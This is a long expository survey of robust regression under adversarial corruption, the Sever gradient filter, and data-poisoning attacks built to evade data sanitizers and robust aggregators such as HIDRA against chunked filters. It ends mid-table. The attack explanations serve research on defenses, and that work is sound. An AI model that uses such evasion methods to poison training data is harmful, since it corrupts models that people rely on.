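
With d = 100 input coordinates and d² = 10,000 examples, the artificial dataset in these programs has about a million unknowns. Even a program limited to products of at most four unknowns would need a matrix with about 500 billion rows.

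For Gaussian inputs with an unknown covariance matrix, *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the error of this approach to order ση log(1/η) with about d²/η² examples, regardless of κ. Earlier sum-of-squares algorithms needed more than polynomial time to reach that error. The new algorithm is also differentially private, meaning that changing one person's data hardly changes the distribution of its output.

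### Robust gradient descent and the condition number

All the methods so far that work for any unknown covariance matrix need at least about d² examples. Robust gradient descent, which Adarsh Prasad and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs only about d/η. It starts from any b and computes the vector (b·x − y)x for every example. Over clean data, these vectors average to Σ(b − β), the gradient of half the mean squared residual, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The algorithm estimates this average with a robust mean estimator, moves b a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The same procedure works for other losses, such as the logistic loss.

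In 2020, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave a version that runs in time of order ndκ/η⁶. This is nearly linear in the dataset size nd, but the factor 1/η⁶ is a trillion when η = 0.01. *Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) removes that factor and uses an accelerated form of gradient descent that needs about √κ steps instead of κ, which reduces the running time to order nd√κ.

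The method's weakness is its dependence on κ. If the inputs are scaled so that their largest variance is 1, the gradient estimate has an error of order √η(σ + |b − β|). The gradient is κ times shorter than b − β when b − β points in the direction where the inputs vary least. When κ√η exceeds 1, the error can therefore be larger than the gradient, and a step may lead away from β. To rule this out, the proof requires η to be below order 1/κ². For κ = 25, 1/κ² is 0.16%, so the guarantee does not cover a noise rate of 1%. When the guarantee applies, the prediction error is of order σκ√η.

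Jambulapati and colleagues trace this factor κ to the algorithm's use of Euclidean distance to estimate gradients and measure progress, although the target is prediction error. Converting between the two introduces a factor of √κ for the gradients and another √κ for the coefficients.

### Alternating between fitting and filtering

A second algorithm in the same paper avoids one of these factors by tracking prediction error directly. It gives each example a weight and repeats two steps.

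1. Fit b by weighted least squares.
2. Multiply each example's input by its residual. If the average squared coordinate of these vectors is too large in some direction, reduce the weights of the examples responsible.

In the one-dimensional case above, the corrupted example has an unremarkable residual of −1, but the product of its residual and its input is about −1,000. This raises the average squared product over the dataset to about 1,000, compared with about 4 for the clean examples alone. The filter therefore finds the corrupted example, even though trimming by residuals misses it.

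The proof shows that b has a prediction error of order σ√(ηκ) if b is nearly the least-squares fit to the weighted data and the products of residuals and inputs are not too spread out. Reweighting can break the first condition and refitting can break the second, but both steps reduce the weighted sum of squared residuals. If a refit hardly reduces this sum, the old fit was already good enough. The algorithm therefore needs about 1/η refits, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the dimension.

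This algorithm tolerates noise rates up to order 1/κ instead of 1/κ², but the 2021 analysis required about d²/η³ + d/η⁴ examples. Jambulapati and colleagues asked whether the better error required more data. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) prove that it does not for Gaussian inputs, where about d/η⁴ examples are enough for the same algorithm.

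The requirement of order d² examples came from a condition on the clean data. For every direction u, after setting aside at most a fraction η² of the examples, the average of (x·u)²(x·v)² must be bounded for every other direction v. The proof checks this on a fine grid of directions whose size is exponential in d, so the failure probability of each check must be exponentially small in d. The 2021 paper used a general inequality for random matrices that gives a failure probability of about e^(−n/d), so n had to be at least of order d².

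Adil and colleagues instead split v into parts parallel and perpendicular to u. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, the coordinates along these two parts are independent. (A change of coordinates reduces other Gaussian inputs to this case.) After they set aside the examples with (x·u)² above 20/η, the sums stay close to their expected values except with probability about e^(−η²n). For a fixed η, a number of examples proportional to d is then enough, up to logarithmic factors.

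### Comparing the guarantees

The table is adapted from the comparison by Adil and colleagues for Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. Sample sizes and running times omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses η = 0.01, κ = 25 and σ = 1 and ignores constants.

| Method | Examples | Running time | Prediction error | Requirement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering yx, covariance known (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | d/η² | Polynomial | ση log(1/η) | None on κ | 0.05 |
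| The same after estimating the covariance | d²/η² | Polynomial | ση log(1/η) | None on κ | 0.05 |
| Sum of squares (Bakshi and Prasad) | d²/η² | Polynomial | ση^(3/4) | None on κ | 0.03 |
| Sum of squares (Anderson and colleagues) | d²/η² | Polynomial | ση log(1/η) | None on κ | 0.05 |
| Accelerated gradient descent (Jambulapati and colleagues) | d/η | nd√κ | σκ√η | Small ηκ² | 2.5, but ηκ² is 6.25 |
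| Alternating, 2021 analysis (Jambulapati and colleagues) | d²/η³ + d/η⁴ | nd√κ/η | σ√(ηκ) | Small ηκ | 0.5 |
| Alternating, 2026 analysis (Adil and colleagues) | d/η⁴ | nd√κ/η | σ√(ηκ) | Small ηκ | 0.5 |

Bakshi and Prasad's method has a lower error (0.03 versus 0.05) only because η is not very small. When η is below about 0.02%, the formula η log(1/η) gives the smaller error.

The alternating algorithm's error is about ten times that of the methods that use d²/η² examples, but it runs faster. It uses d/η⁴ examples, which is fewer only when the dimension d exceeds 1/η². At a noise rate η of 1%, that threshold is 10,000 dimensions, where both formulas give a trillion examples.

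### How an adversary can hide a coefficient

An efficient algorithm with far fewer than d² examples probably can't achieve an error smaller than order σ√(ηκ). To see why, suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, v, where the variance is 1/25 = 0.04. The response depends only on the coordinate along v, with a coefficient of 2.5. This coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it changes the response by about 0.5, and its covariance with the response is 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1.

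The adversary replaces 1% of the examples. In half of the replacements, the coordinate along v is 10 and the response is −1. In the other half, they are −10 and 1. Their product is always −10, so the replacements add −0.1 to the covariance, cancelling the original covariance. They also raise the variance along v from 0.04 to about 1, the same as in every other direction. The means, variances and covariances of the data now look as if the response were unrelated to the inputs. A learner that relies on them returns b = 0, with a prediction error of 0.5, which is √(ηκ).

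More generally, let α be the standard deviation of the part of the response that the adversary wants to hide. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can do so without an abnormal variance along v or in the response if, up to constants,

α²/(ηκ) ≤ α² + σ².

When ηκ is small, the inequality holds for α up to about σ√(ηκ). When ηκ is 1 or more, it holds for every α, so the adversary can hide a relationship of any strength. This is why the alternating algorithm requires a small ηκ.

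Higher moments would reveal the attack, but estimating them in all directions takes more data. For a bounded κ, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2018 that an SQ algorithm with error far below √η must make either exponentially many queries or at least one query that takes about d² examples to answer. In their construction, the inputs conditioned on any given response have the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian. Adil and colleagues extend the bound to larger κ and errors far below √(ηκ), as long as ηκ is small.

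The extended bound is weak at low noise rates because it requires only on the order of d²/(√κ·e^(c/η)) examples, for some constant c. With c = 1 and η = 0.01, the exponential is about 3 × 10⁴³, so the bound exceeds d only in more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions. The bound is informative when η is at least of order 1/log d. At a 1% noise rate in realistic dimensions, the theorem does not rule out a better algorithm.

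### When ηκ is large

Adil and colleagues know of no efficient regression algorithm that provably beats the trivial answer b = 0 when ηκ is large and the sample is small. The requirement that ηκ be small might still be a flaw of the known algorithms, because in a related problem, estimating the mean of a distribution with an unknown covariance matrix, an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order √(ηκ) with about d examples even when ηκ is large.

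They also give evidence that no such algorithm exists. Their proof concerns low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial of the whole dataset and compare it with a threshold. Many spectral methods are of this type. The task is to distinguish pure noise from a regression problem in which the adversary has hidden the relationship, as above. If ηκ is larger than some constant, low-degree tests fail unless the number of examples is at least of order

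min(dη²κ², η²d²),

up to logarithmic factors. A regression algorithm that does much better than b = 0 could solve this task, so it should need as many examples. This last step relies on a conjecture that extends the lower bound from low-degree tests to all efficient algorithms.

For η = 0.1, κ = 100 and a million dimensions, the bound is 100 million examples, or 100 times d. The term η²d² is about the number of examples that efficient algorithms seem to need to estimate the covariance matrix well enough to reduce κ to a constant. A 2025 algorithm for this task comes close to that number. When κ is below √d, the other term is smaller, and no known efficient algorithm works with that few examples.

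The bound also matters for privacy, because any differentially private estimator is robust to a small fraction of corrupted examples. If κ is at least √d, the bound suggests that an efficient private regression algorithm using far fewer than d² examples still needs more examples than an exponential-time method.

### When only the responses are corrupted

Clean inputs make new methods possible. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study standard Gaussian inputs that the adversary cannot touch. Each response independently falls to the adversary with probability η, and the adversary then draws it from any distribution, which may depend on the input. The best possible error is of order

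σ(√(d/n) + η/√log(nη²/d + e)).

This tends to zero as n/d grows, even if η stays fixed. When the adversary also controls the inputs, the error cannot fall below order ση, however much data there is.

With a single input coordinate, the method keeps only the examples with |x| above some threshold t and fits them by least absolute deviations. Corrupted responses can shift the fitted response at an input x by about ησ, which changes the slope by about ησ/|x|, so larger inputs give a smaller error. With η = 0.1, σ = 1 and a million examples, using all of them gives an error of about 0.1. Setting t = 3 leaves only about 2,700 examples but reduces the error to about 0.04. Under nasty noise this method would fail badly, because the adversary would place its examples at large inputs.

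The improvement is slow. At η = 0.01, reducing the error to a tenth of ση would take about 10⁴⁷ examples per dimension, ignoring constants. In high dimensions it would also take exponential time, because all inputs have about the same length and the learner has to look for large inputs separately in every direction. The paper proves that SQ algorithms can't get the error below order ση without exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance, and gives similar evidence for low-degree tests. Ordinary Huber regression achieves error of about ση here without a filter.

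The gain also depends on how the adversary selects which responses to corrupt. If it can choose any η fraction of them and add arbitrary errors, the limit is again of order ση. At the other extreme, if the corrupted noise does not depend on the inputs, the error is of order σ√(d/n)/(1 − η), and learning is possible even when most responses are corrupted.

### When the adversary corrupts single coordinates

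In a dataset that combines many sensors, a fault may affect one entry of an example and leave the rest intact. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, let the adversary change each input coordinate, and the response, in up to an η fraction of the examples. With 100 coordinates and η = 0.01, it can then damage every example. The clean inputs are standard Gaussian, and three simple methods cover nearly all cases:

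- Treat every damaged example as fully corrupted and use an ordinary robust algorithm at noise rate ηd. The error is of order ηdσ, provided ηd is below 0.49.
- Estimate each coefficient separately, as the robust mean of the response times one coordinate. The error is of order η√d·√(|β|² + σ²).
- Return b = 0. The error is |β|.

The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the best of these by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited data and computing time, except possibly in a narrow range of η near 1/d. For example, when d = 100, η = 0.001, σ = 1 and β has length 1, estimating the coefficients separately gives an error of about 0.014, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary robust algorithm. If β instead has length 100, the error from separate estimation rises to about 1, and the ordinary algorithm is better.

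The repeated subtraction that earlier removed the dependence on |β| does not work here, because a single corrupted coordinate can make b·x wrong. Subtracting b·x from the responses can therefore raise the share of corrupted responses from η to ηd.

Once η reaches order 1/√d, no algorithm does substantially better than b = 0. For d = 10,000, the theorem applies at noise rates of 7% or more. The proof compares data generated by β, whose coefficients are all equal, with data generated by −β. Without noise, the response is proportional to the sum of the coordinates, which is typically about √d in size. Reversing the sign of that sum requires shifting each coordinate by only about 2/√d. Two Gaussians this close together overlap almost completely, so the proof pairs examples from the two datasets so that each coordinate differs in only about a 1/√d fraction of pairs. An adversary that erases the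 differing coordinates makes the two datasets indistinguishable.

This adversary only erases entries, so the learner can see which ones are missing. The lower bounds therefore hold for missing data too, and they match the errors that the three methods achieve when the adversary secretly replaces entries with false values. Thus, knowing which entries are bad improves the best possible error by at most a constant factor.

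## Sever: filtering gradients around an ordinary learner

Most learning programs, from support vector machines to neural networks, adjust a list of parameters w to reduce an average loss. Each example has a gradient, the vector of rates at which its loss changes with each parameter. Training ends when these gradients average to about zero. Corrupted examples can harm training only by distorting that average, so a filter designed for estimating means can protect many different learners.

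*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to add a filter to existing training software without changing the software. The user supplies a learner and a bound σ on how much the clean gradients vary.

1. Train the learner on the remaining examples as if they were all clean.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters, subtract the average gradient, and find the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
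3. If the variance in this direction is at most a constant times σ², stop and return the fitted parameters.
4. Otherwise score the examples along this direction and remove those above a random threshold, as in the spectral filter for means. Then return to step 1.

With squared loss, an example's gradient is its input times its residual, so the alternating regression algorithm in the previous section has the same structure as Sever.

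### Why harmful examples need large, aligned gradients

Suppose training stops at poor parameters, where the gradients of the clean examples still average 0.5 in some direction. The average over the whole training set is zero, so the corrupted examples must cancel the clean ones. If they make up 1% of the data, their gradients must average 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 49.5 in the opposite direction. They add at least 0.01 × 49.5² ≈ 24.5 to the variance along that direction, while clean examples with a variance of 1 add only about 1.2.

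Corrupted gradients do harm only when they are both large and aligned, and this combination produces a large singular value. Large gradients that point in random directions mostly cancel each other, and small gradients have little effect even if they all point the same way.

Simpler scores, such as gradient length or loss, can miss such examples. Gradient length may not distinguish them from clean examples, for the same reason that pruning by distance fails for means. Their loss can also be small, as it was for the corrupted regression example at x = 1,000 in the previous section.

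### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers nasty noise. It requires a set of good examples, containing at least a fraction 1 − η of the training set, that meets two conditions at every w the learner may choose:

- the variance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction;
- their average gradient is within σ√η of the average over the clean distribution.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns an approximate critical point of the true average loss, where no small change to w reduces the loss at a rate above order σ√η plus the learner's own tolerance. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the σ√η term is 0.1.

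The proof has two cases, depending on whether the filter removes any examples after a round of training. If it does, on average it removes at least as many corrupted examples as good ones. If it removes none, the gradients vary little in every direction, so the corrupted examples can have shifted the average gradient by at most order σ√η. Training has already brought the average gradient over the remaining examples close to zero, so the true average gradient is also small.

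The argument requires at least two thirds of the examples to remain and allows up to a fraction 11η to be removed, so it covers noise rates up to about 3%.

For a neural network, a critical point may be a poor solution. Ordinary training can also end at one, but the theorem does not rule out corrupted examples steering the network towards a worse critical point than it would reach without them.

Convex losses allow a stronger conclusion. Along the straight line from the returned w to the best parameters, the slope of a convex loss never decreases. If the slope is at least −δ at w, it stays at least −δ along the whole line, so the loss at w exceeds the minimum by at most δ times the line's length. When all permitted parameters lie within distance r of the origin, this gives an excess loss of order rσ√η.

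If the loss also curves upwards by at least ξ in every direction, the slope rises by at least ξ per unit of distance. It can rise by only 2δ in total, so w lies within 2δ/ξ of the best parameters, and the excess loss is at most 2δ²/ξ, which is of order σ²η/ξ. For r = 10, σ = ξ = 1 and η = 0.01, the earlier bound is 1 and this one is 0.01, again ignoring constants.

In linear regression, the residuals grow as w moves away from the true coefficients, and the spread of the gradients grows with them, so no small σ works for all w. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore run Sever several times, each time restricting w to a smaller ball around the previous answer, where a smaller σ is enough. The proof requires η to be at most of order 1/κ², the same limit as for robust gradient descent in the previous section.

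### Robust gradients at every step

The robust gradient descent from the previous section instead protects every training step from corrupted data. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, estimate each gradient with the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala.

Their analysis assumes Huber's model and covers convex losses that curve upwards in every direction. Suppose the error of each gradient estimate is at most b plus a times the distance from w to the best parameters, where a and b are constants. If a is smaller than the least curvature ξ, every step shrinks the distance by a constant factor, up to a term proportional to b, so the final error is of order b. For linear regression with well-conditioned inputs and enough data, b is of order σ√(η log d), where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the responses. The proof uses a fresh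 batch of examples for each step, so that w does not depend on the data used to estimate the next gradient. Prasad and colleagues regard this as a theoretical convenience.

In their tests on synthetic regression data with 10% outliers, every other method they tried became less accurate as the dimension grew, while theirs did not. In a classification test, the outliers had flipped labels and greatly enlarged inputs. Ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean test label wrong, and a support vector machine got about half wrong.

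They also reconstructed photographs of faces after covering up to 28% of the pixels with random blocks. Their method had a root mean square error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.13 for the best alternative. The lowest possible error with the same 20 reference images was 0.05.

Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse a similar method in an appendix, which runs their own filter at every step. This method needs a weaker condition than Sever, because the set of good examples may be different for each w. Sever removes examples permanently, so one set has to work for every w.

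However, filtering at every step is slow. A step of stochastic gradient descent normally uses only a few examples, but a robust estimate has to process the whole dataset. Sever usually needs only a few training runs, and each run can use fast software written for the particular problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues also observed that when removals were permanent, most later filtering steps removed nothing.

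Other researchers have since used robust gradient estimates in different kinds of training. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) adds robust estimates of second derivatives, and *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to agents whose environment responds to their behaviour.

### Spam classification

For their main classification test, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 4,137 emails from the Enron corporation and tested it on 1,035 more, each described by 5,116 numbers. They added outliers using 96 settings of an attack that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues had designed to evade data filters.

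The tested version of Sever differs from the one in the theorem. It removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples after each training run, for a fixed number of rounds, and it treats spam and legitimate emails separately. The share depends on η and on the size of the smaller class, in case all the outliers are in that class. For example, if 30% of the emails were spam and η were 3%, two rounds would remove about 10% of each class.

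The comparison included training with no defence and five alternatives. Four of these repeat the same loop of training and removal but score examples differently:

- by the distance of the input from the mean;
- by the loss;
- by the length of the gradient;
- by the distance of the gradient from the average gradient.

The fifth, RANSAC, trains on random subsets and keeps the best result. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave RANSAC an advantage by choosing the result with the lowest test error.

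Without outliers, the error on test emails was 3%. When 1% of the training emails were outliers, the worst error over all the attacks rose to 7.34% with Sever and to between 13.43% and 20.48% with the other methods. No single attack defeated all the other methods, but a user does not know in advance which attack to expect, and so cannot pick the method that would withstand it.

### Outliers that only later rounds reveal

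With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error after two rounds was 13.53%. Its error was at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks at this noise rate, but much higher on the other six.

In these six attacks, the filter could not detect some outliers at first. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, so an example far enough on the correct side of the hyperplane has a gradient of zero. When one group of outliers pulls the hyperplane far enough, a second group can end up on the side that matches its false labels. The second group's gradients are then zero, so the filter cannot detect it.

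Removing the first group lets the hyperplane move back. The second group is now on the wrong side, so it has large gradients and starts to distort the fit. The next round of filtering can detect this group, but if training ends before that round, the classifier is still badly wrong.

When Diakonikolas and colleagues reran the six attacks with three rounds, removing a smaller share in each, the error was at most 7.4%. They chose to use a third round after seeing the failures, and did not report new attacks designed to survive three rounds. The version in the theorem has no fixed number of rounds. It continues until the gradients no longer vary too much, so it would keep filtering while newly exposed outliers still produced a large variance.

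On synthetic data with 500 input coordinates, the error without outliers was 5.8%. With up to 3% outliers, the worst attack on Sever raised the error to 9.05%. A defense that removed examples with large losses had an error above 30% with only 1.5% outliers.

### Predicting the activity of drugs

For the regression test, Diakonikolas and colleagues used 4,084 chemical compounds, each described by 410 numbers. The learner was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They trained it on 3,084 compounds to predict biological activity and tested it on the other 1,000.

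Their attack cancels the relationship between inputs and responses, as in the hidden-coefficient example in the previous section. Let S be the sum of yx over the clean examples. The adversary adds m outliers, each with input S/(αm) and response −β. Together they contribute −(β/α)S to the sum, so if α = β the total is zero, and ridge regression returns w = 0 and predicts zero for every compound. Diakonikolas and colleagues adjusted α and β separately to make the outliers harder for the other methods to find, and added slight random variation to the inputs.

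At w = 0, the gradient of each outlier is β times its input. All the outliers have nearly the same input, so their gradients are almost perfectly aligned. Sever gave them far higher scores than most clean examples, whereas the other filters gave them scores within the normal range.

With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods. The error without outliers was 1.23. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter. They removed mainly clean examples, which increased the share of outliers in the remaining data.

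Sever had a clear advantage only when the fraction of outliers exceeded about 5.5% on the drug data, or 1.5% on synthetic data. With few outliers, every method had a lower error on the drug data than ordinary training on the original dataset. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers that all the methods removed.

### The theorems and the tests

The experiments fall far outside the conditions of the theorems.

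| | Theorems | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for spam data, η = 1% | About 500,000, times a logarithmic factor | 4,137 |
| Examples for drug data, η = 10% | About 10¹⁵ | 3,084 |
| Removal rule | Random threshold, until the variance is low | Fixed share, for a fixed number of rounds |
| What the user must know | A bound σ on the spread of clean gradients | The noise rate η |
| What the adversary may do | Replace examples | Add examples |

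The sample sizes come from the formulas d/η for classification and d⁵/η² for regression, with constants set to 1. Including the logarithmic factor, which is about 13 for the spam data, raises the requirement to nearly 7 million emails. For regression with Gaussian inputs, the 2026 analysis of the alternating algorithm reduces the requirement from d⁵/η² to d/η⁴, or from 10¹⁵ examples to about 4 million.

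The guarantee for classification is also weak, because it allows an excess hinge loss of order η^(1/4), which is 0.32 for η = 0.01. This exponent comes from limiting the length of w to r = η^(−1/4), which turns the convex bound above, of order rσ√η, into η^(−1/4) · √η = η^(1/4). A larger limit would weaken this bound, while a smaller one could exclude good classifiers.

The proof assumes that few inputs lie close to any hyperplane in order to show that the limit on w does little harm. Word counts violate this assumption, because all emails that lack a particular word lie exactly on one hyperplane. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the bound of 0.32 would allow an error of 32% or more. The theorem does not explain why the measured error was far lower, at 7.34%.

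Removing a fixed share of the data helps in small samples because it avoids the kind of variance threshold that discarded clean data in Anderson and Phillips's tests. But Diakonikolas and colleagues set the share using the true noise rate, which a user would have to guess. They also used uncorrupted data to choose the strength of the penalty on large coefficients.

The small spam dataset may also have made the attacks more effective. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) varied the size of a training set of handwritten digits while keeping the share of poisoned examples at 3%. Both attacks in that test did less damage as the training set grew.

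### Limits that Diakonikolas and colleagues discuss

Sever's main assumption is that clean gradients do not vary much in any direction. This seemed to hold for the datasets in the experiments, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest. If the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 elsewhere, σ must be 10. The filter then allows variances of order 100 in every direction, so even where the clean variance is 1, an adversary can shift the average gradient about ten times as far as it could if σ were 1.

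An error proportional to η would be better than one proportional to √η but, as with mean estimation, this needs stronger assumptions than a bound on the variance.

Sever works best when many roughly independent features each help predict the answer. A neural network might learn such features, but corrupted data could distort them. The paper suggests learning the features from a dataset known to be clean and reusing them for other data from the same field.

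### Cheaper filters for large models

For a neural network with 10 million parameters trained on 50,000 examples, the gradient matrix has 500 billion entries and takes up 2 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, consider Sever's memory requirement prohibitive for typical deep networks. Computing a separate gradient for each example is also awkward with batch normalisation, a common technique that makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch.

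Liu and colleagues' alternative applies when the adversary can change only labels. For a network with a single output, an example's gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, multiplied by the gradient of the output itself. A false label changes only the first factor, a single number, so it can rescale or reverse the gradient but cannot otherwise change its direction. At each training step, they drop the examples for which this factor is largest in absolute value.

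This filter doesn't need singular vectors or separate gradients for all the parameters. Under suitable bounds on the clean gradients, it also reduces the error from order √η to order η. But with squared loss it amounts to dropping the examples with the largest residuals, which fails when an adversary also controls the inputs.

In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) also filter examples by loss instead of gradient to reduce computation. Each step computes the losses of k randomly chosen examples and updates the model using one example picked at random from those with the lower losses. For suitable convex problems, the method converges quickly if k is large enough relative to the number of corrupted examples. In experiments on regression and classification, choosing from a moderately large group of low-loss examples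 often worked better than always taking the one with the lowest loss.

### Tests against less conspicuous attacks

Sever's own experiments used attacks that aimed for high test error. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) instead had the attacker try to cause damage while keeping the added examples inconspicuous. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The researchers tested several defences, including Sever, on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances.

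Sever and two other methods that remove suspicious examples usually helped at low poisoning rates and did worse at high ones. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and increased the error at higher rates. When the attacker gave most weight to staying inconspicuous, the attacks did less damage, but most defences were worse than using no defence. Results for neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences generally performed worse than they did for linear regression.

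Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that enough poisoned data pulls the fitted model so close to the poisoned examples that they have smaller errors and gradients than the clean ones. A filter that scores examples at the fitted parameters would then remove clean data. This is consistent with Sever's theorem, whose proof covers noise rates only up to about 3%.

They propose their own defence, BayesClean, which does not require an estimate of the poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian regression model, which gives a range of plausible responses for each input, and rejects examples whose responses fall outside it. In their tests, BayesClean outperformed most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was competitive at low poisoning rates against attacks designed only to cause damage.

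## Attacks on data filters, and certificates that hold for a given dataset

The tests of Sever used particular attacks, and a filter that withstands those may still fail against one that nobody has tried. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past filters. By adding bad examples equal to 3% of the clean data, they raised classification error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

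One response is to compute, for a particular dataset, a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. Researchers call this limit a certificate.

### Five detectors without a guarantee

Koh and colleagues tested five common detectors. Each one gives every training example a score, removes the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and leaves the rest to a support vector machine. The scores are:

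- the distance from the mean of the example's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class means;
- the loss under a classifier trained on the whole corrupted dataset;
- the length of the part of the input that lies outside the main directions of the data;
- the distance to the fifth-nearest training example.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which detector it would face, so Koh and colleagues judged each attack by the lowest of its five error rates. Older attacks, whose designers had not considered filters, failed to get past the detectors.

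Even without full knowledge of the learner, the new attacks worked against every detector except the one based on loss. This held when the learner used a different loss function or passed over the data only once. An attack that could not control the inputs, and could only add real examples with flipped labels, did far less damage.

The attacks also worked better on some datasets than on others. With 3% added data, they hardly affected a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, but raised the error from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more input coordinates (89,527 for the film reviews) and their classes are harder to separate.

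### Why the bad examples look ordinary

Some detectors score an example by the examples near it, and an attacker can add those. If several bad examples lie close together, each has near neighbours, however far the group is from the clean data. A large enough group can also create one of the main directions of variation in the data, and a classifier is more likely to fit a group than a single point, which keeps the group's loss low.

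Grouping the added examples does not necessarily weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, examples placed at just two distinct points, one from each class, can produce any classifier that a more varied set can. The proof assumes that the detector accepts a fixed, convex region of inputs for each class.

Detectors based on distance from a class mean are harder to mislead in this way, since 3% of the data cannot move the mean far. But they accept any example at a normal distance, and in thousands of dimensions many such examples can all push the classifier in the same direction. Pruning by distance failed for the same reason in mean estimation.

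A stronger penalty on large weights limits the influence of any single example, but it usually made the attacks more damaging against the distance-based detector. Under the stronger penalty, the classifier had less freedom to fit the bad examples without getting clean ones wrong.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) reports a similar failure on photographs with small alterations. On average, 248 of the 500 images that an outlier detector removed were bad, compared with 200 when images were removed at random.

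Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector would solve the problem. Even if a detector models Gaussian data perfectly, an adversary can still shift the average by adding points that each look typical.

### Attacks on filters that have a proof

None of the five detectors came with a guarantee against all attacks. The spectral filter for means has one, and grouping the bad points does not hide them from it, because a distant group still raises the variance. The filter removes points that lie far out along the direction of greatest variance, whereas the fourth detector keeps them.

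An attack on an algorithm with a proven guarantee can only do as much damage as the guarantee allows, or exploit a condition of the guarantee that the program or the data do not meet. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, did both with the HIDRA attack.

Their tests used federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices and could send the server any vectors. This gives an attacker more power than controlling training examples, which influence the vectors only indirectly.

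In low dimensions, HIDRA keeps the variance just below the filter's stopping threshold and so achieves the full shift that the theorem allows. It did much more damage in high dimensions because practical versions of the filter split each vector into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filtered each chunk separately to avoid computing with a huge covariance matrix.

A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 such chunks. An adversary that shifts each chunk's mean by the permitted amount shifts the mean of the whole vector by √320, or about 18, times as much. No individual chunk exceeds its threshold, but a filter applied to the whole vector would detect the attack, because it adds 320 times as much variance along the combined direction as it does in one chunk.

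HIDRA lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7%. It lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points on pictures of clothing and by 62 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5 points in the same tests. On the clothing pictures, HIDRA still reduced accuracy by more than 70 points using only 5% of the devices.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational problem is fundamental, since the standard way to find the direction of greatest variance takes time of order d³. But their tests used only 100 vectors. A program can find the same direction from a 100 × 100 table of inner products, which takes about 3 billion multiplications for 320,000 parameters. This method becomes slow only when there are many vectors as well as many parameters.

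*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a filter for whole vectors that runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. It uses a fast randomised method to find the direction of greatest variance approximately. It replaces the fixed variance threshold with a check for convergence, so the user does not need to know the variance of the clean data. The error bound does not grow with the dimension.

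RandEigen was more than 300 times faster than the earlier filter above 8,000 dimensions. It countered all ten attacks in the tests, including HIDRA, but HIDRA was designed for deterministic filters, so its failure is weaker evidence about attacks aimed at RandEigen. Without an attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by at most 2 points. The proof requires η below 1/12, but the filter still worked when η was 20%. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might shift each training step only slightly and still achieve its aim over many steps.

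Sever has also been tested against stronger attacks. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the attacker first chooses a bad classifier and then seeks examples whose gradients at that classifier cancel those of the clean data. The table shows by how many percentage points this attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits. In the last two columns, the attacker had to keep the poisoned inputs within the range of the clean ones.

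| Model | Added examples, relative to clean data | No defence | Sever | No defence, limited inputs | Sever, limited inputs |
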